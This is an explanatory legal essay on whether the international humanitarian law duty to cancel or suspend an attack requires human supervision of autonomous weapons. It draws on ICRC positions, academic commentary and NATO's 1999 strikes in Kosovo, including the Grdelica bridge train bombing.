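# Does the Duty to Cancel an Attack Require Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons, and Which Existing Weapons Would That Outlaw?

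## What is the duty to cancel an attack, and why do autonomous weapons put it in question?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose an army fires a missile at an ammunition depot. While the missile is in flight, a school bus stops beside the depot, and the officer in charge sees it through a drone's camera. If destroying the depot would not justify the deaths on the bus, the officer must steer the missile into an empty field if possible, but can do so only if the missile can receive commands in flight.

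Suppose the army had instead sent out an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without human intervention once someone has activated it, and that no officer was watching. Some lawyers, campaigners and states infer from the duty to cancel that an army may use such a weapon only if a human supervises it and can stop it. Others find no such requirement in the rule.

### The rule and the precautions around it

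Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and codifies the rules on attacks in international armed conflict, sets out the duty to cancel an attack. It requires the attacking side to call off or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the likely civilian losses would be out of proportion to the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Lawyers disagree about what "becomes apparent" means and to whom it must be apparent. Suspension, the milder remedy, can be enough when the danger to civilians is temporary, as when a bus has stopped beside a military depot to change a tyre and the attack can resume after it leaves.

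The first ground applies the principle of distinction. Parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Because those circumstances change, an object's status can change. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it carries them. People's status can change too, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. Some things, such as medical units, have special protection.

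The bus raises the second ground, proportionality. The depot is still a military objective with the bus beside it, and nobody is aiming at the bus. But proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians and their property that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. The attacker must judge in advance, based on what they can foresee, so the number of deaths afterwards does not settle whether the judgement was lawful. If the bus were full of children, the expected harm would be plainly excessive for an attack on a minor depot. If the depot held shells that the enemy was about to fire into a crowded city, competent officers might disagree about whether the harm was excessive, and the duty to cancel might not arise.

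Article 57 sets this clause among several other precautions. The idea is older than the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, trace it to a Hague convention of 1907, under which a naval commander who had to act at once against military targets in an undefended port still owed the town "all due measures" to limit the harm. Their chapter belongs to a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL. The study's numbered rules run closely parallel to the treaty's clauses:

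| Clause of Article 57 | What the attacker must do | Limit in the treaty text | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | None | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the target is a military objective | "everything feasible" | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | "all feasible precautions" | 17 |
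| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack | None | 18 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | None | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians effectively and in advance | "unless circumstances do not permit" | 20 |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar military value, pick the one least dangerous to civilians | "When a choice is possible" | 21 |

Most of these duties, including verification, the choice of weapon and the warning, apply during planning, before anyone fires. The duty to cancel applies if the facts change after a sound plan is made, or if someone discovers in time that the plan was wrong. In remarks to a round table in Sanremo, a speaker for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) described the duty to take precautions as continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes into it.

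### The missing word, and the states it affects

As the third column of the table shows, the drafters put no limit on the duty to cancel, although they limited verification and the choice of weapon to what is feasible and gave the duty to warn its own exception. The clause on disproportionate attacks also has no limit, but it doesn't need one, because an attacker can always refrain from launching. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that an attacker cannot call back some attacks once they have begun, such as those made with a missile or a field gun. On its face, the treaty therefore requires something that is sometimes impossible.

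Customary law words the duty differently. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice as law, and it doesn't depend on states signing a treaty. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) sets out the ICRC study's findings, including Rule 19, which requires each party to do "everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" on the same two grounds. In IHL, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The ICRC's online casebook lists factors that bear on feasibility, including the safety of the attacker's own forces, the availability of alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for more important targets.

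The added words excuse the officer whose missile has no receiver. But they also require "everything" feasible, and a critic could reply that it was feasible, a week earlier, to load a missile that had a receiver. One of the main disagreements between the readings is whether the duty covers that earlier choice.

Which wording applies depends on the state and the war. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. Henckaerts explains that customary law binds every state regardless of what it has ratified. Rule 19 also covers internal conflicts, where it binds armed opposition groups as well as governments. Additional Protocol I does not cover internal conflicts, apart from certain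 wars of liberation.

So an argument that rests on the missing word "feasible" can apply to France or Germany in a war against another state, but not to the United States or Israel, whose companies make some of the weapons that recur in this debate, and not in a civil war. The argument may be weak even for the treaty's parties. The ICRC's most recent account of the law, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 with later updates, cites Article 57(2)(b) and Rule 19 together as one obligation to do "everything feasible". But Rule 19 summarizes what states do and accept. Nobody negotiated it word by word, so it is risky to rely heavily on a single adjective in it.

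### What makes a weapon autonomous

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The paper's working definition is very close to the ICRC's. Under both, a person activates the weapon, its sensors then measure signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is a general description, stored by its makers or users, of a kind of target. Both definitions centre on two functions, selecting the target and applying force to it. Jensen defines autonomy more broadly, as an encoded goal plus the ability to act on it, but treats the same two functions as the key to the legal question.

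The definition includes weapons that don't use artificial intelligence, such as a landmine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition excludes a missile that navigates by itself to a building an officer has picked, or locks on to a target chosen beforehand, because a person selected the target. It also excludes software that recommends targets to a commander.

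Weapons with some degree of automation can leave the human in one of three positions:

- A human approves each strike. The machine may find and propose the target, but nothing happens until a person consents. Strictly speaking this is not an autonomous weapon, since a person makes the selection.
- A human watches and can override. The weapon selects and fires by itself, and an operator can stop it. Warships carry close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles in this way. According to the ICRC, real-time supervision by an operator who can intervene is the arrangement for almost all autonomous weapons in present use, mines being the great exception.
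- Nobody can intervene. The weapon has no link to an operator, or the link has failed, or events move too fast for a person to react.

Jamming the radio turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, possibly halfway through its mission. Some armed forces may want unsupervised weapons from the start, because autonomous weapons can keep working where the enemy blocks communications. Boulanin and colleagues mention this advantage, along with faster reactions. Jensen quotes the writer Shelby Smith on the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can circle for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars. Smith thinks the limits a user sets on such a weapon's range may provide some control without the need for human monitoring.

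Who picks the target is a separate question from whether anyone can stop the weapon. A ship's close-in gun picks its own targets, but an operator can switch it off. With an ordinary artillery shell, a person picks the target but nobody can stop the shell once it is fired, so opponents of mandatory supervision ask whether its supporters also mean to ban artillery.

### A rule written for people

Article 57 places its duties of verification, weapon choice and restraint on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The cancellation clause does not specify who must act, but it assumes that something can become apparent and that someone can respond. The missile strike on the depot fits that assumption. The officer knows what the missile will hit, where, and when to within seconds, and so can tell at once that a picture of a bus at the fence matters to the attack.

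An autonomous weapon that homes in on radar emissions could endanger the same bus. At noon a commander activates the weapon over a district twenty kilometres across, after checking that the only radars there are military. At three o'clock the crew of an enemy radar truck parks next to the stranded bus and switches on the radar. The weapon detects an emission that matches its target profile and dives. It has no sensor that can detect the bus. The commander does not know that the truck has stopped there, that the weapon has selected it, or that there is a bus, so no person has all the facts that would call for cancelling the attack.

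The ICRC raises this difficulty when it points out that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike or exactly when and where. Boulanin and colleagues describe it as a shift in time, because the user commits to force further in advance than with a traditional weapon, based on assumptions about later conditions. An attacker with a rifle also makes such assumptions, but they have to hold for only a second or so, while an autonomous weapon may require them to hold for an afternoon.

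The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Most of the legal assessment therefore takes place at activation. The duty to cancel still applies after that, because the ICRC also holds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, and it cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence. Jensen, by contrast, argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify that a human must carry it out, so a machine able to do the analysis properly would satisfy them.

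Boulanin and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to two conceptions of IHL. Under the first, armed forces may combine people and machines however they like as long as the effects are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. They found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement compliance requires.

There are three main readings of the duty to cancel an attack. On the strict supervision reading, a human must watch every attack and be able to stop it until impact. The qualified supervision reading requires supervision and a means of intervening, either for autonomous weapons or wherever these are feasible, and accepts substitutes such as a self-deactivation mechanism. On the feasible-action reading, anyone who learns that an attack is unlawful must stop it if they can, but no one has to choose a weapon that can be stopped.

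## When does the duty arise, on whom does it fall and when does it end?

Under the cancellation clause of Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", but the clause does not specify who must do this, what that person must know, or when it is too late to act. The three readings fill these gaps differently.

### Who has to act

The ICRC's online casebook entry *Precautions in attack* lists cancelling an attack as a general duty, separate from the additional obligations that Article 57(2)(a) places on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

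At the diplomatic conference of 1974–77 that produced the treaty, delegates argued over the phrase in 57(2)(a). Switzerland complained that it might burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities, and said it would apply the article (Article 50 in the *Draft additional protocols*) to high commands only. Jensen, who quotes the record, says Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar statements. According to the ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the treaty, which Jensen also quotes, the worry had some basis, but a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The Swiss view suits planning better than cancelling, because a general can verify a target from headquarters but the person who sees a red cross on the roof is usually in the aircraft.

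Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, treats cancelling as a personal obligation of any member of the armed forces who learns during an operation something the planners did not know. The 1987 Commentary, which Quéguiner cites, applies the clause to planners but primarily to those who carry out the attack. The Australian military manual gives the example of an aircrew ordered to bomb a supposed command centre. If the crew see a protective emblem on the building, they must hold off, report it and ask for confirmation. If nobody can confirm that the target is military, they may not bomb it. They cannot use their orders as an excuse, because on Quéguiner's reading no instruction issued before an attack is final.

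Proportionality is harder to leave to the person at the trigger. Suppose planners decide to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an advancing army. A tank driver who knows about only one of the bridges may find the harm there excessive, although the operation as a whole is lawful. Some commentators conclude that only those who gave the orders are criminally responsible in such a case. Quéguiner thinks this allows soldiers to assume too much. If the driver sees that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under the bridge, the driver must at least let them leave, or ask a superior to confirm the order in light of the new facts. This requires the driver only to notice that the facts differ from those the plan assumed, not to weigh up the whole campaign.

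With an autonomous weapon there is no driver. Nobody has orders to attack that bridge at that moment, so the person who primarily owes the duty is missing, but other people still owe it. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, under which people who neither plan nor decide upon an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that the target may be protected. If a drone crew from another unit saw the bus parked beside the radar truck, they would have to warn the commander who had activated the radar-seeking weapon. Their warning would save the bus only if the commander could still stop the weapon.

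### What has to become apparent

On the narrowest reading of "becomes apparent", the duty arises only when someone receives information that the attack should not go ahead, and it is unclear how much information is enough. On 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed vehicles on the roads near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed some 70 to 75 civilians. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), written by a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), gives a rough chronology. The first bomb fell at about 11.10. At about 12.40 someone voiced a doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13.00 an order apparently went out to suspend the attacks until someone had verified the target. According to Quéguiner, NATO sent a slower aircraft to look,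 and cancelled the attacks after hearing that the convoy was partly civilian.

The committee said that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected civilians were present. By its own chronology, however, about twenty minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop, and one F-16 seems to have dropped three more bombs between 12.35 and 12.45. If "apparent" means established, NATO stopped earlier than its duty required. But the Australian aircrew has to stop on much weaker evidence, an unexplained emblem. This lower threshold seems the better reading, because the drafters provided for suspension as well as cancellation, and suspension suits an attacker who is still unsure.

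Quéguiner adds that the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but could still be liable because the doubts should have surfaced before the first wave of attacks. Their fault would be not checking earlier. If the duty arose only when new information reached the attacker, an attacker could avoid it by switching off the camera. Quéguiner rules out such deliberate avoidance, since a soldier may not carry on in "wilful blindness". The cancellation clause leaves open whether attackers must go further and keep searching for reasons to stop, so lawyers answer that question from the surrounding duties.

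One of these is verification. Quéguiner, citing the Spanish jurist Jorge Urbina, holds that planners must update their information about the target if time passes before the attack. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, likewise says that parties cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The ICRC says attackers should collect and analyse information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The ICTY committee thought that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets during operations.

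The other is the duty of constant care in Article 57(1). Jenks and Liivoja (2018), in *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, argue that this paragraph has legal force of its own and is not just a preamble. It applies to all "military operations", including movements and manoeuvres made with a view to combat, whereas the rest of the article deals with attacks. They adopt an International Law Association study group's view that constant care is a positive and continuous obligation to reduce risk and prevent harm, which an armed force meets by exercising due diligence. The *Tallinn Manual* experts went further for cyber operations and required awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation.

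This partly supports the case for requiring supervision. A commander who activates a weapon at noon and then leaves it unsupervised is still conducting a military operation at two o'clock, and owes some explanation of why nobody checked the district. But due diligence is a standard of conduct and varies with what people can do. Quéguiner says that the duty to verify does not oblige a party to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but that the party must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. So an army with a drone over the district must look at the pictures, but an army does not break the rule by having no drone.

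Constant care also doesn't require a person watching, because it can be taken years in advance through design. For example, Jenks and Liivoja say engineers should build an autonomous aircraft so that it doesn't crash into civilian property when its communication link fails. They also suggest that if driverless supply vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely piloted ones, constant care might oblige states that had driverless vehicles to use them.

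Watching an attack may not reveal that its target is protected. Markham and Schmitt (2013) recall in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* that American aircraft twice bombed ICRC warehouses by mistake during the campaign in Afghanistan that began in 2001. The missiles landed where the crews had aimed them, and the mistake lay in the targeting process. To prevent the strikes, a crew able to divert the missiles would also have needed to know what the buildings were.

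### One attack or many?

The duty is to cancel or suspend "an attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. With a single bomb, the attack is easy to identify. With an autonomous weapon that can strike several times over many hours, the ICRC considers it an open question whether the whole mission is one attack or each strike is a separate one, and whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or only when it selects a target.

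The ICRC holds that each time the weapon selects and engages a target, it carries out a separate attack that began at activation. This follows from its view that humans must complete the legal assessment by activation. The ICRC also points to the law on landmines, where several rules that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. An odd consequence of this theory is that a commander who activates a weapon at noon has begun a number of attacks that nobody can count until the evening, and perhaps none if the weapon returns without firing.

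It is worth seeing how much turns on this. Suppose an autonomous aircraft with six small missiles patrols a district, hunting for armoured vehicles. It destroys one at one o'clock. At two, refugees begin to stream along the district's only road, and an officer sees them. The aircraft isn't firing at anything. There are three ways to describe the situation:

- If the mission is one attack, the attack is under way and the officer must suspend what remains of it if the expected harm has become excessive.
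- If each strike is an attack that began at activation, any attacks still to come are also under way, and the officer must suspend those that would be unlawful.
- If an attack begins only when the aircraft selects a vehicle, nothing is under way at two o'clock. But people can cancel an attack that has not begun, and Quéguiner observes that they usually do so before the first bomb has fallen.

The officer has to act on all three descriptions. The officer can still suspend the attack between strikes, even if nobody can stop a missile after the aircraft has fired it. A weapon system can therefore let its users suspend an attack even if none of its munitions can be called back.

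The descriptions do differ over proportionality. Several states assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", so if a six-hour mission is a single attack, a commander might weigh the deaths from one bad strike against the gains from five good ones. The ICRC allows this only within limits. If an army launches loitering weapons at enemy radars as part of one concerted assault on an air-defence system, the commander may judge each strike in light of the advantage sought from the whole assault. Without such a connection, each strike must be justified by its own advantage. The attack as a whole must also be a finite event, so a commander cannot treat an open-ended patrol as one attack and keep offsetting the deaths from some strikes against the gains from others.

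The descriptions also differ over how long the duty to gather information lasts. The ICRC demands fresh information "during the conduct of the attack", which covers the entire afternoon if the attack begins at activation, but only a few seconds if it begins when the weapon selects a target. In the second case, the duty of constant care has to cover the rest of the afternoon.

### How late is too late?

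The duty to cancel an attack could end when the user releases the weapon, at the last moment when someone can still intervene, or at impact.

| End point | Artillery shell | Missile that takes commands in flight | Autonomous weapon with no link to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Ends when the gun fires | Ends at launch, although the crew could still divert the missile | Ends at activation |
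| Last moment for intervening | Ends when the gun fires | Ends shortly before impact | Ends at activation |
| Impact | Lasts for the whole flight, and nobody can perform it | Lasts through the final seconds, when nobody can perform it | Lasts until the final strike, perhaps for hours, and nobody can perform it |

The simplest rule is that the duty ends when the weapon is released, and Jensen describes it as continuing until the attack is "actually launched". That rule gives a strange result for weapons that crews can steer after launch. At a press briefing on 18 April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had launched a weapon at an enemy radar and then noticed a church close to it. The pilot steered the weapon off the target and let it explode in the woods. Quéguiner treats this as a case of the cancellation duty applying after launch. This is only one anecdote, and the pilot may have been following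 NATO policy rather than a legal obligation. But it is hard to believe that the law would have allowed a pilot who saw that the damage would be excessive to do nothing because the missile was already in the air. The purpose of the rule is to spare civilians when someone learns that an attack is unlawful while it can still be stopped, and how long it can be stopped depends on the weapon.

The clause covers artillery fire, but not shells already in flight. People cancel plans and orders, and they suspend activities, but once a shell is in the air, the gunners have already carried out the order to fire it. For a single shell, it is more natural to say that the act of violence was complete when the gun fired, and that only its consequences remain, than to say that the act continues until the shell lands. On the second description, the treaty, taken literally, would require the gunners to do something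 impossible. Artillery rarely fires a single shell, however. If a battery has orders to fire forty rounds and an observer sees a bus arrive after the sixth, nobody can recall the shells in the air, but the battery can suspend the attack by holding its remaining fire.

If the duty lasts until impact, nobody can act on it in the last seconds before a shell lands. It has a practical effect only if an attacker breaks it by having chosen a weapon that nobody could stop. That makes it a rule about the choice of weapons, which the drafters dealt with in another clause, 57(2)(a)(ii), where they required only feasible precautions. Ending the duty at the last moment when someone can intervene fits the text and the church incident better. But it leaves a gap, because an attacker who gives up the means of intervening ends the duty earlier, at activation if the weapon has no link. Whether the law allows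 this has to be settled under the rules on the choice of weapons.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

At about 11.40 on 12 April 1999, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia, which NATO regarded as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. Two bombs, one after the other, hit a five-carriage passenger train that was crossing the bridge. The ICTY committee counted at least ten dead and fifteen injured. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) gave the reported death toll as twelve or more.

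The accounts disagree about how the bomb was guided, which determines how late the crew could have diverted it. The committee called the weapons laser-guided, then quoted the US deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, who called the one that hit the train "electro-optically guided". Amnesty cites a *New York Times* report that the weapon was an AGM-130, which flies by satellite guidance at first and which a crew member can steer by a video image as it nears the target. On any of these accounts, someone could still influence the weapon after its release, unlike an artillery shell.

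NATO's supreme commander in Europe, General Wesley Clark, said that the pilot had launched from many miles away and was staring at the aim point on a five-inch screen when the train appeared, with "less than a second to go". By then the weapon was locked on and the pilot could not dump it. Clark showed the cockpit video to the press. Months later a German newspaper reported that the video had run at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman told Amnesty that analysts sped up the tapes to get through each day's footage. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical study, argued that the crew had much longer to react than NATO claimed. The committee accepted that he might be right, but thought that even then the person controlling the bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, while flying at high speed and busy with other tasks.

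Clark's explanation and the committee's differ in their legal significance. According to Clark, the train became apparent only after it was too late to intervene. The committee concluded that the person controlling the bomb "failed to recognize the arrival of the train" while the bomb was in flight, so the facts that called for cancelling never became apparent in time. Nobody could have done anything with one second to spare, but with seven, a crew member who noticed the train at once might have steered the bomb into the gorge. The committee also observed that the aim point dropped by a couple of feet within a few seconds of impact, which it took as a sign that the crew was targeting the bridge and not the train. If a crew member made that adjustment, the bomb could still be steered then. The committee found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Amnesty's main complaint about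 that bomb concerned the period before launch, when this aircraft or another could have flown over to check for trains.

The second bomb is much harder to defend. The crew knew they had hit a train. The pilot circled back because the bridge was still standing and he "believed he still had to accomplish his mission", in Clark's words. He aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had entered, but smoke and cloud covered the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the bomb hit it again. Clark called the bridge relatively long, but Wenz estimated its length at 50 metres. A train of five carriages would be longer than that, so aiming at the far end offered the passengers little protection.

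Amnesty concluded that the second strike appeared to violate Article 57, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, an argument NATO had not made. The committee split over whether the crew had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. That recommendation is compatible with Amnesty's conclusion and doesn't show that the second bomb was lawful, because the committee was looking for crimes, which required intention or recklessness, not just negligence. Its summary of commanders' duties does not mention cancelling. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told IWPR, a news service that followed the tribunal, that her office, unlike Amnesty, needed evidence that could survive a criminal trial. She also suggested that Amnesty might have had less information and less experienced experts. The United States owed the duty to cancel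 only under customary law.

It makes little difference whether the two bombs were one attack or two. If the attack was the mission to destroy the bridge, the crew should have suspended it after the first bomb. If each bomb was a separate attack, they should not have launched the second. Either way, they needed no abort capability, because they only had to keep the second bomb on the aircraft. They did need to recognise that hitting a train had changed the case for attacking the bridge, and they had time to think about it while they circled back. An unsupervised autonomous weapon with two bombs and a bridge as its target profile would also have detected that the bridge was still standing, and would have struck again unless its makers had equipped it to recognise a passenger train and hold its fire.

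## What is the case that the duty requires human supervision?

The crew over the Grdelica gorge could have kept their second bomb on the aircraft. Supporters of mandatory supervision are worried about an attacker who has launched a weapon and can no longer learn anything about the attack or stop it. Few of them set out their argument in full, but put together from what they write, it runs roughly like this:

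1. The duty to cancel binds people, so a person has to perform it.
2. The duty continues after someone has activated the weapon.
3. A person can perform it only with information about the attack as it unfolds and a means of stopping it.
4. Someone who has a duty must not put it out of their own power to perform it.

It follows that anyone who activates a weapon that leaves them without the information or the means is in breach.

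### Who relies on which premise

The ICRC relies heavily on the first premise. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only human beings can apply the law for them. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, made the same point to a meeting of states in April 2015, calling the law "a human framework, addressed to humans".

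The first premise alone doesn't show that supervision is required. In those remarks Article 36 concluded from it instead that each attack must be small and short enough for a commander to gather and assess the relevant facts. It said a user has less control if the weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a broader target profile, or among more people and objects that match the profile. A weapon that searches for targets for ninety seconds over an empty stretch of sea might meet this requirement without supervision.

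The argument therefore also needs the second premise. The ICRC supports it by arguing that instructions given in advance are not enough. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, defend it in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) against the Dutch government, which holds that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. They accept that this may work for targets that planners already know about and can map with reasonable certainty. But if a weapon searches for targets among civilians, they argue, the Dutch approach separates the state's duty of care from its agents' ability to influence what happens. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars. While it circles, the enemy may move a mobile radar from empty country to a site near a school or hospital.

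None of the four premises mentions autonomy, so they apply to every weapon. Anyone who wants to confine the conclusion to autonomous weapons has to add that their users, like the Harpy's, know less than other attackers about what they will strike and when.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks, because a commander may have an off switch but too little information about the district to have a reason to press it, or may have the information but no means of stopping the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also doubt that putting an operator at a console always supplies both. People tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only role is to override choices that a machine has already made. As weapons get faster, operators may only appear to have control.

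In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini asked designers to give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the weapon is about to strike. They conceded that some defensive weapons have to respond faster than a human can follow. For those they suggested special arrangements, such as a display that uses colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. So the third premise also counts against some weapons that have a supervisor.

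### From "must cancel" to "must be able to cancel"

The argument depends most on its fourth premise but gives it the least support. The premise can be tested by comparison with a driver, who must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. If a driver knowingly takes out a car with no brakes and hits someone, no court would accept "I couldn't stop" as a defence, because the driver should have left the car at home. A duty to stop would be worth little if people could escape it by removing their brakes. A commander who sends out a radar-seeking weapon with no communications link seems to have no better defence when the truck parks beside the bus and the attack can't be cancelled.

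A driver without brakes who travels through empty streets has not failed to stop for anyone, but still commits an offence because traffic law separately requires brakes. The duty to cancel an attack is also conditional, since it arises only if a reason to cancel becomes apparent. A commander whose unsupervised weapon flies for six hours over a district where nothing changes has not failed to cancel anything. Supporters of supervision seldom say which rule they think such a commander broke by activating the weapon. It may be a separate rule, such as the duty of constant care or the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons. If they mean the cancellation clause itself, they must show that it contains an unwritten rule about equipment.

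A duty to act does not always include a duty to become able to act. In France and Germany, it is a crime not to help a person in danger when one could do so safely, but nobody has to learn to swim in case a stranger falls into a river. An opponent of mandatory supervision could say that a commander with no communication link to a weapon is like a bystander who can't swim. One might reply that the comparison seems unfair because the commander created the danger by launching the attack, whereas the bystander did not push anyone into the river.

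 The attacker, like the driver, created the danger, and the law usually expects more of people who do that.

Even drivers need not always be able to stop. A loaded freight train can take more than a kilometre to stop, so its driver often can't avoid hitting a car that has stalled on the line. Lawmakers allow freight trains anyway, but they require signals, and barriers at many crossings, to keep people off the track. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning may well have an excuse. A commander might have one too if the enemy jams the link to the weapon, although an attacker should usually expect jamming in a war.

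The comparison therefore supports a weaker principle than the fourth premise. People who create a danger must not needlessly give up the means of averting it, and if they cannot have those means, they must compensate in some other way. This principle is enough for the qualified supervision reading but not for the strict one.

### The ICRC: supervision or a substitute

The ICRC's position paper bases its case for supervision on the duty to cancel. The ICRC says autonomous weapons "need to be designed" to let users monitor and assess the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, so that they can cancel or suspend an attack when required. The original version of October 2025 has the same wording.

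Weapons that do not allow this "must be equipped" with an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, and with a back-up that deactivates them, so that they stop working as autonomous weapons once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were launched. The ICRC accepts this substitute, so its position falls within the qualified supervision reading.

A self-destruct device limits how long a weapon is dangerous, but it does not cancel an attack that has become unlawful. The ICRC does not describe the device as responding to the arrival of civilians. If the radar-seeking weapon activated at noon were set to destroy itself at six, it would still dive at the truck beside the bus at three. If the ICRC believed that users must always be able to cancel an attack, it could not accept the device as a substitute for supervision.

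The ICRC can perhaps accept it because its test at activation is so demanding and covers every change that users could reasonably foresee. The ICRC also wants states to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians and to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. If users met all these conditions, a supervisor would mainly be needed for what nobody could have foreseen. The ICRC does not treat a built-in device as enough by itself to meet the duty to take feasible precautions.

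The ICRC appears to be describing present law rather than proposing new law, since the passage comes in its discussion of how existing rules apply and cites the existing duty to cancel in support. The ICRC also says that its recommendations are "grounded in existing IHL principles and rules", and that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead states to impose many of the limits it proposes.

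Yet it goes straight on to recommend a treaty with requirements for supervision and intervention, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of a weapon's design. Its own historical examples suggest some caution too. When states wanted weapons to switch themselves off, they wrote that into treaties:

- In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if the user loses control of them.
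- In 1996 they limited how long some landmines may remain operable.
- In 2008 they exempted some munitions from the ban on cluster munitions, but only if, among other conditions, each submunition can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

This shows that states have not been content to let lawyers infer a requirement for such devices from a general duty. It does not prove that the general law lacks that requirement, because states sometimes use a treaty to spell out obligations they already have.

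The best evidence of how the ICRC reads present law is the wording of its proposed treaty rule. The rule would require states to ensure "to the maximum extent feasible" that a human can supervise the weapon effectively and intervene in time. States could rely on self-destruction or self-neutralisation only where this is not feasible. If present law already required a means of intervening in every autonomous weapon, the ICRC would be asking states to relax the law, which is very unlikely to be its aim. It seems more likely that the ICRC thinks present law sometimes obliges an attacker to choose a weapon that can be stopped, and wants a treaty to make this a general rule of design.

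### Amoroso and Tamburrini: control that varies with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the required level of human control depend on what a weapon is for, where it operates and what it can do, and they reject any single rule for all weapons. They distinguish five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of labour | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
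|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack | If states agree, for example for targets that humans chose during planning |
| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks, and a human supervises and can abort | If states agree, for purely defensive weapons such as those that shoot down incoming shells |
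| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a human's |

A weapon stays at the first two levels until states agree on an exception for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this is safer than the ICRC's approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and allows the rest under constraints, because a state could not exploit a gap in the list of bans. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of the stricter levels. They would therefore require a human to choose the radar that a Harpy NG attacks, and would not accept an operator who merely watched the weapon and could call it off.

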